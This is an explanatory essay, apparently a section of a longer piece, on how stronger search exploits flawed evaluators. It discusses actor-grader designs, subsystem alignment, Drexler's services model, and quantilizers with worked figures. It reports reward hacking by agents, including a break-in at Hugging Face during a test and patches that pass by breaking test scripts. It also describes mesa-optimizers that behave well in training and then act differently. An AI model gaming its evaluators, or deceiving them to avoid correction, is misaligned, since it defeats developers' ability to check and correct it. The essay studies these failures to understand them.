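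About 87 per cent of the puzzles with a lost answer involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network found the right move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

The errors did not come from the training objective, because the network learns to imitate the choices of a tree search that would have strongly favoured the correct moves. The network also assigned a higher value to the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of the puzzles. A planner inside a network can therefore find the right answer, and habits produced by the same training can still override it.

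## Whether the fault lies in the search or in the score

Researchers disagree about what to change when stronger search makes a system worse. Some would correct the score, some would weaken the search, and others would change how designers divide a system into parts. The eight cases so far offer a way to test their arguments.

### Correcting the score

On one view, the fault lies in the evaluator. The search only finds errors that were already there, so the remedy is a better evaluator. Machine translation fits this view well. Exact search produced mostly worthless translations with the original score, but after a change in training it worked about as well as beam search.

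Two other cases fit less well. Stronger tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Adding a planner to a robot controller inflated the controller's value estimates, so in that case the search made the evaluator worse rather than only revealing existing errors.

In one sense, the fault must lie in the score, because if the score equalled the true value of every candidate, the highest-scoring candidate would always be the best one available. In practice, how close an evaluator has to come to this depends on the size of the search. A search through 1,000 random candidates has a 1 per cent chance of including an exploit if exploits make up about 1 in 100,000 candidates. To be 95 per cent confident that exploits are that rare, developers would have to check about 300,000 random candidates without finding one. To keep the risk at 1 per cent in a search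 through 10,000 candidates, they would have to check about 3 million.

Yu and colleagues, who penalised unfamiliar answers in best-of-n, doubt that improving reward models is enough, because developers can collect examples of good answers fairly easily but cannot list every way a bad answer might score well. With each of the three reward models the researchers tried on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew.

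Their penalty also changes the score, but it does so by keeping the search close to answers that the reward model can assess reliably. The penalty therefore has to depend on how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. When they based it on the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal activity, accuracy with 512 answers fell from 81.0 to 74.9 per cent.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes some exploits to a weakness of the search. The agents were competent enough to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. The paper concludes that better exploration may not be enough to prevent this, because the problem comes from capable models optimising an imperfect score.

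### Searching for the highest rating

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that some systems have a deeper fault than an inaccurate score. Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose the designers want the system to make diamonds, and build the actor to find the plan with the highest rating. A plan that causes the grader to wrongly predict a huge number of diamonds will then get a higher rating than a plan that makes a few real ones. A more capable actor will be better at finding such misleading plans, and nothing in its objective steers it away from them.

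Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he starts looking for flaws in his mother's judgement. Exploiting those flaws gets him what he wants, while the first child gains nothing by fooling anyone.

The argument is about what a finished system searches for, so it does not rule out using a grader during training. It also does not apply to someone who thinks of five plans for the day and picks the one that sounds best, since that person is not looking for plans that exploit errors in their own judgement. The danger arises when a system searches a huge range of plans for the highest rating. Turner thinks a more intelligent grader would not solve the problem, because an actor that understands the grader can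 target its weaknesses. Turner estimated a chance of about 95 per cent that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor.

Other alignment researchers replied that a grader only has to be good enough that the actor it grades cannot exploit its remaining errors. Some also thought the argument works mainly against simple graders that never change, and that a grader could combine a very large number of judgements and keep learning.

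The experiments on command-line tasks provide some evidence for both sides. Repairing the verifiers helped a great deal against an agent that did not know how they worked, but much less against one that could read their code.

Another reply is that Turner's alternative has a similar problem, because designers who try to give a system the right goal directly may give it a slightly wrong one. The child who was supposed to value hard work might instead value difficult courses, and enrol in harder and harder ones while his grades fall. A system that learned to value "pretty, transparent rocks" instead of diamonds might fill the world with quartz. A grader also has an advantage, because people can revise its ratings later without settling every question about their values in advance.

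Turner answers that a slightly wrong goal is less dangerous than a slightly wrong grader. A system that cares about diamonds will try not to fool itself about them, whereas one that cares about ratings will look for errors in them. The critics accept this distinction but say it matters little to the designers. If the system's idea of a diamond differs from the designers' idea, it will still exploit the mismatch when it tries to make more "diamonds".

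Both game-playing networks learned from a correct reward. The Sokoban planner ended up with very nearly the goal its designers wanted, but the CoinRun agent headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. Giving a system a goal of its own therefore avoids one source of error, but whether that goal is the right one depends heavily on the training examples. Neither experiment shows how much harm a slightly wrong goal would do in a much more capable system.

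Turner's argument would be wrong if applied to every powerful search. KataGo's search looks for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and KataGo wins more games when it searches more. AlphaEvolve's search for sphere arrangements was also safe, because its exact check left no errors to exploit. Turner is concerned with plans for acting in the real world, where people rarely have such a complete check.

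### Parts that work at cross purposes

The conflict between an actor and a grader is one example of what Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment, the problem of stopping a system's parts from working against the whole. In their example, one part of an agent forms beliefs and aims only to make them accurate, while another chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the part that chooses actions becomes much more capable than the other, it may find it easier to change the beliefs than to change the world. A heating controller of this kind could warm its own thermometer instead of the room.

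Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend robustness to relative scale, meaning that a design should keep working when one part becomes much stronger than another. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. If either network gets too far ahead, training can fail because the useful learning signal disappears.

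Designers create parts with different goals because dividing a problem makes it easier to solve. A system that builds houses might give the stairs to a part whose only goal is to design good stairs. The stairs must suit the house, but if the part has to understand everything about the house, the division has saved no work. It is also hard to give a part a task without encouraging it to convince the rest of the system that the task is done. A coordinator that relies on its sub-agents' reports faces this difficulty.

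Demski and Garrabrant think these problems may be manageable when people design all the parts. They worry more about mesa-optimizers, which no one designed. A mesa-optimizer might behave well during training to be kept, then act differently afterwards.

A simple puzzle shows why testing cannot always rule out a delayed failure. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no practical amount of testing is enough. Reading the program might be a much faster way to find out whether it will ever print a 0. Researchers have largely deciphered the planner inside the Sokoban network, although that network is tiny by current standards.

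Much of the criticism concerns the idea that parts have goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant themselves write that their two-part agent is "not particularly realistic". In the comments on their post *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Garrabrant adds that a system is much more likely to go wrong in a random direction than to go wrong because one part pursued its assigned goal too well.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in the same comments that a part can pursue a subgoal within limits. When writing an article, Shah aims to write a good one without checking how each sentence serves a larger purpose, but also doesn't spend unlimited time on it or try strange new methods. A part of an AI system could likewise have limited time, a restricted set of actions or only familiar strategies.

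Another commenter, the blogger nostalgebraist, points out that engineers deal with imperfect goals all the time. The machine-learning models that nostalgebraist builds can affect the world only through their outputs, which engineers can restrict from outside the model. One of these models chooses which items to show a user, so not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI took its place. David Manheim, who studies flawed metrics, replies that the basic difficulty doesn't depend on intelligence, because if designers cannot give a part the full objective, it will work towards something else.

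The robot planner example supports Manheim's reply. Strengthening the search without strengthening the value function made the whole controller worse, even though neither component had beliefs about the other or any wish to deceive it. Demski and Garrabrant's advice about relative scale is therefore useful even for components that are nothing like agents.

Restricting a system's outputs, as nostalgebraist suggests, does not prevent distortion. A translation program can only produce text, and exact search still made its translations useless. The restriction does limit the damage, since an empty translation cannot harm anything outside the program. It does so less reliably when people act on the output, as they do when a model selects what they see.

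### Services with bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether very capable AI needs to resemble a single agent. His alternative is a large collection of services, each performing a particular kind of task, such as translating documents or designing computer chips. Together they could eventually automate nearly everything people do, including the development of new services. Some services could be agents, but the collection would not need to be one.

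Drexler's answer to subsystem alignment is that a system can be highly capable at a task without having goals beyond it. A service can have a limited task, a fixed amount of computing and a deadline. On this view, a translation service would have no reason to seek money or control over its users' computers, however good its translations became.

KataGo's search did nothing but analyze Go, even when it examined ten million positions per move. But a component can cause trouble without a wider goal. GenProg searched only for patches that passed tests, and some of the patches it found passed by breaking the script that ran the tests.

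The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a harder case for Drexler. If METR is right about their motive, they had no goal beyond the test they were taking, but giving them a limited task did not limit the methods they used. When a component has a wide interface, designers have to restrict what it can do as well as the task it is given.

One objection to Drexler is that someone who wants to make money would pay a great deal for an agent that could pursue that goal by any means with little supervision. If so, people will build such agents even if a collection of services would be safer. Demski and Garrabrant raise another objection. They accept that the obvious precaution is to search for ways to make stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs, but they expect powerful optimisers to become more like agents because that would help them.

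Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, finds some merit in Drexler's ideas but thinks the future of AI is much more uncertain than Drexler often implies. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that the services model fits current AI "quite well", although language models turned out very differently from anything he had expected. Language models fit the services model only in part. People mostly give them separate tasks, as expected under that model, but a single language model can perform many kinds of task and act as an agent in any of them.

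### How a quantilizer works

Designers can limit how strongly a component selects instead of limiting its task. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the proposal, and one of its examples is a system told to make money on the stock market. A system that looks for the most profitable strategy might cause a crash, whereas a quantilizer would usually pick a profitable strategy that a person might have used.

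A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of candidates, such as the actions that people would take in the same situation.
2. Rank the candidates by score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, and draw one candidate from it at random. Candidates that were more common to begin with remain more likely.

If q is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary search for the highest score.

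Let P(a) be the probability of candidate a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer selects a with a probability of at most P(a)/q, because it discards some candidates and divides the probability of the rest by q. If harm cannot be negative, this also limits the expected harm:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidates is an exploit and q is 0.01. The quantilizer draws from the top 1 per cent of candidates, and exploits can make up at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 10 per cent of that group. They reach this limit when every exploit scores in the top 1 per cent. An ordinary search through all the candidates would then choose an exploit every time.

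We can apply this to the rare-exploit example in the first section, where exploits have a true value of −5 but score higher than all other candidates.

| Fraction kept (q) | Exploits among the draws | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.69 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 2.07 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.93 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5 |

Moderate selection works well here, but when q is 0.001, only exploits are left. Demski and Garrabrant warn about this. Lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, and the failure can be sudden.

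Designers can choose q based on how large an average overestimate they can accept. If the evaluator overestimates candidates from the trusted distribution by an average of c, it overestimates the quantilizer's choices by an average of at most c/q. Suppose each exploit scores 10, which is 15 too high. With one exploit per 1,000 candidates, c is 15 / 1,000 = 0.015. Designers who can accept an average overestimate of 0.75 should set q to 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02. They don't need to know which candidates are exploits, but they do need a reliable value for c.

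### Quantilizers and best-of-n

In best-of-n, each of the n draws produces candidate a with probability P(a), so the chance of returning a is at most n × P(a). Choosing the best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the example, best-of-100 returns an exploit 9.5 per cent of the time and has an expected true value of 1.79, compared with 10 per cent and 1.93 for the quantilizer.

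The quantilizer does slightly better because it makes fuller use of the limit. Taylor proved that any method with a higher expected score must make some candidate more than 1/q times as likely as before. A reader commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as simpler and almost as good. Another suggests drawing many answers from a language model and picking at random from the top few per cent, which approximates a quantilizer directly.

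The same calculation applies to the headline about the bombing in Thailand, whose empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700. If a program drew translations at random from the model and quantilized them by probability with q = 0.01, it would return the empty one at most 3.7 per cent of the time. Its translations might still be bad, because it would still be using the wrong score.

### What the guarantee assumes

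How well a quantilizer works depends on its trusted distribution. Turner objects that it is unclear which distribution to use, or whether any value of q would select mostly good plans. People's past actions may be a reasonable choice for a familiar task. A language model is a worse choice if its training has already taught it to exploit evaluators. If 1 per cent of its answers are exploits and they score higher than all the rest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only exploits.

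The guarantee can also fail if the score leaves out large benefits, as Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose 1 in 1,000 of people's actions does 1,000 units of hidden harm and another 1 in 1,000 does 1,000 units of hidden good. These effects cancel on average. But if the harmful actions score highly and the beneficial ones do not, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose the harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and never choose the beneficial ones. Its average hidden effect is then −100, even though 100 times the original average is still zero.

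Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. When the possible harm has a fixed limit but the hidden benefits do not, either imitation or ordinary optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. In a companion post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers it an open question whether many important tasks meet the conditions under which quantilizing is best.

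Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If each decision has a 10 per cent chance of choosing an exploit, a system that makes 20 independent decisions has an 88 per cent chance of choosing at least one. The problem is worse if harm requires a combination of unusual actions. Suppose a disaster requires two actions in a row, and people take each one once in 1,000 times, so that they cause the disaster about once in a million attempts. A system that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01 could take each one 100 times as often, or 10 per cent of the time. It would then cause the disaster once in 100 attempts, which is 10,000 times the human rate.

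Quantilizing complete plans avoids this multiplication because the limit then applies to the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for multi-step decisions in environments with finitely many states and actions.

### What a quantilizer gives up

The limit applies to rare good candidates as well as to exploits. If a language model finds a correct proof once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will return a correct proof at most once in 1,000 attempts. A search with an exact proof checker could continue until it found one. Quantilizers are therefore a poor choice when the evaluator is reliable and the aim is to discover something people would almost never produce.

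Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune also limits search, but it needs a sample of true scores. A quantilizer needs only an estimate of how harmful its trusted distribution is, though its designers may have to use a more cautious setting than necessary.

A quantilizer also might not remain a quantilizer. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a second agent that maximises the score, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would rarely do this if the people whose actions make up the trusted distribution rarely did. Demski and Garrabrant are less reassured, because a quantilizer that improves itself or builds a successor has no particular reason to preserve its own limit.

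Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor substitute for the real objective. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise this score leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, another agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

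The quantilizers achieved more of the real objective than the maximising agents on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball and on a task with a car in a valley. This was the opposite of what the theory suggested, because only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee.

A shortage of examples may be part of the explanation. Carey had 3,835 human attempts at Hopper but only 380 pinball games, and the top 1 per cent of 380 games is about four. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but Carey used neural networks that had learned to imitate one from a small sample. Drawing many answers from a language model avoids this difficulty for single answers, but a contributor to a discussion published by Forethought still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.
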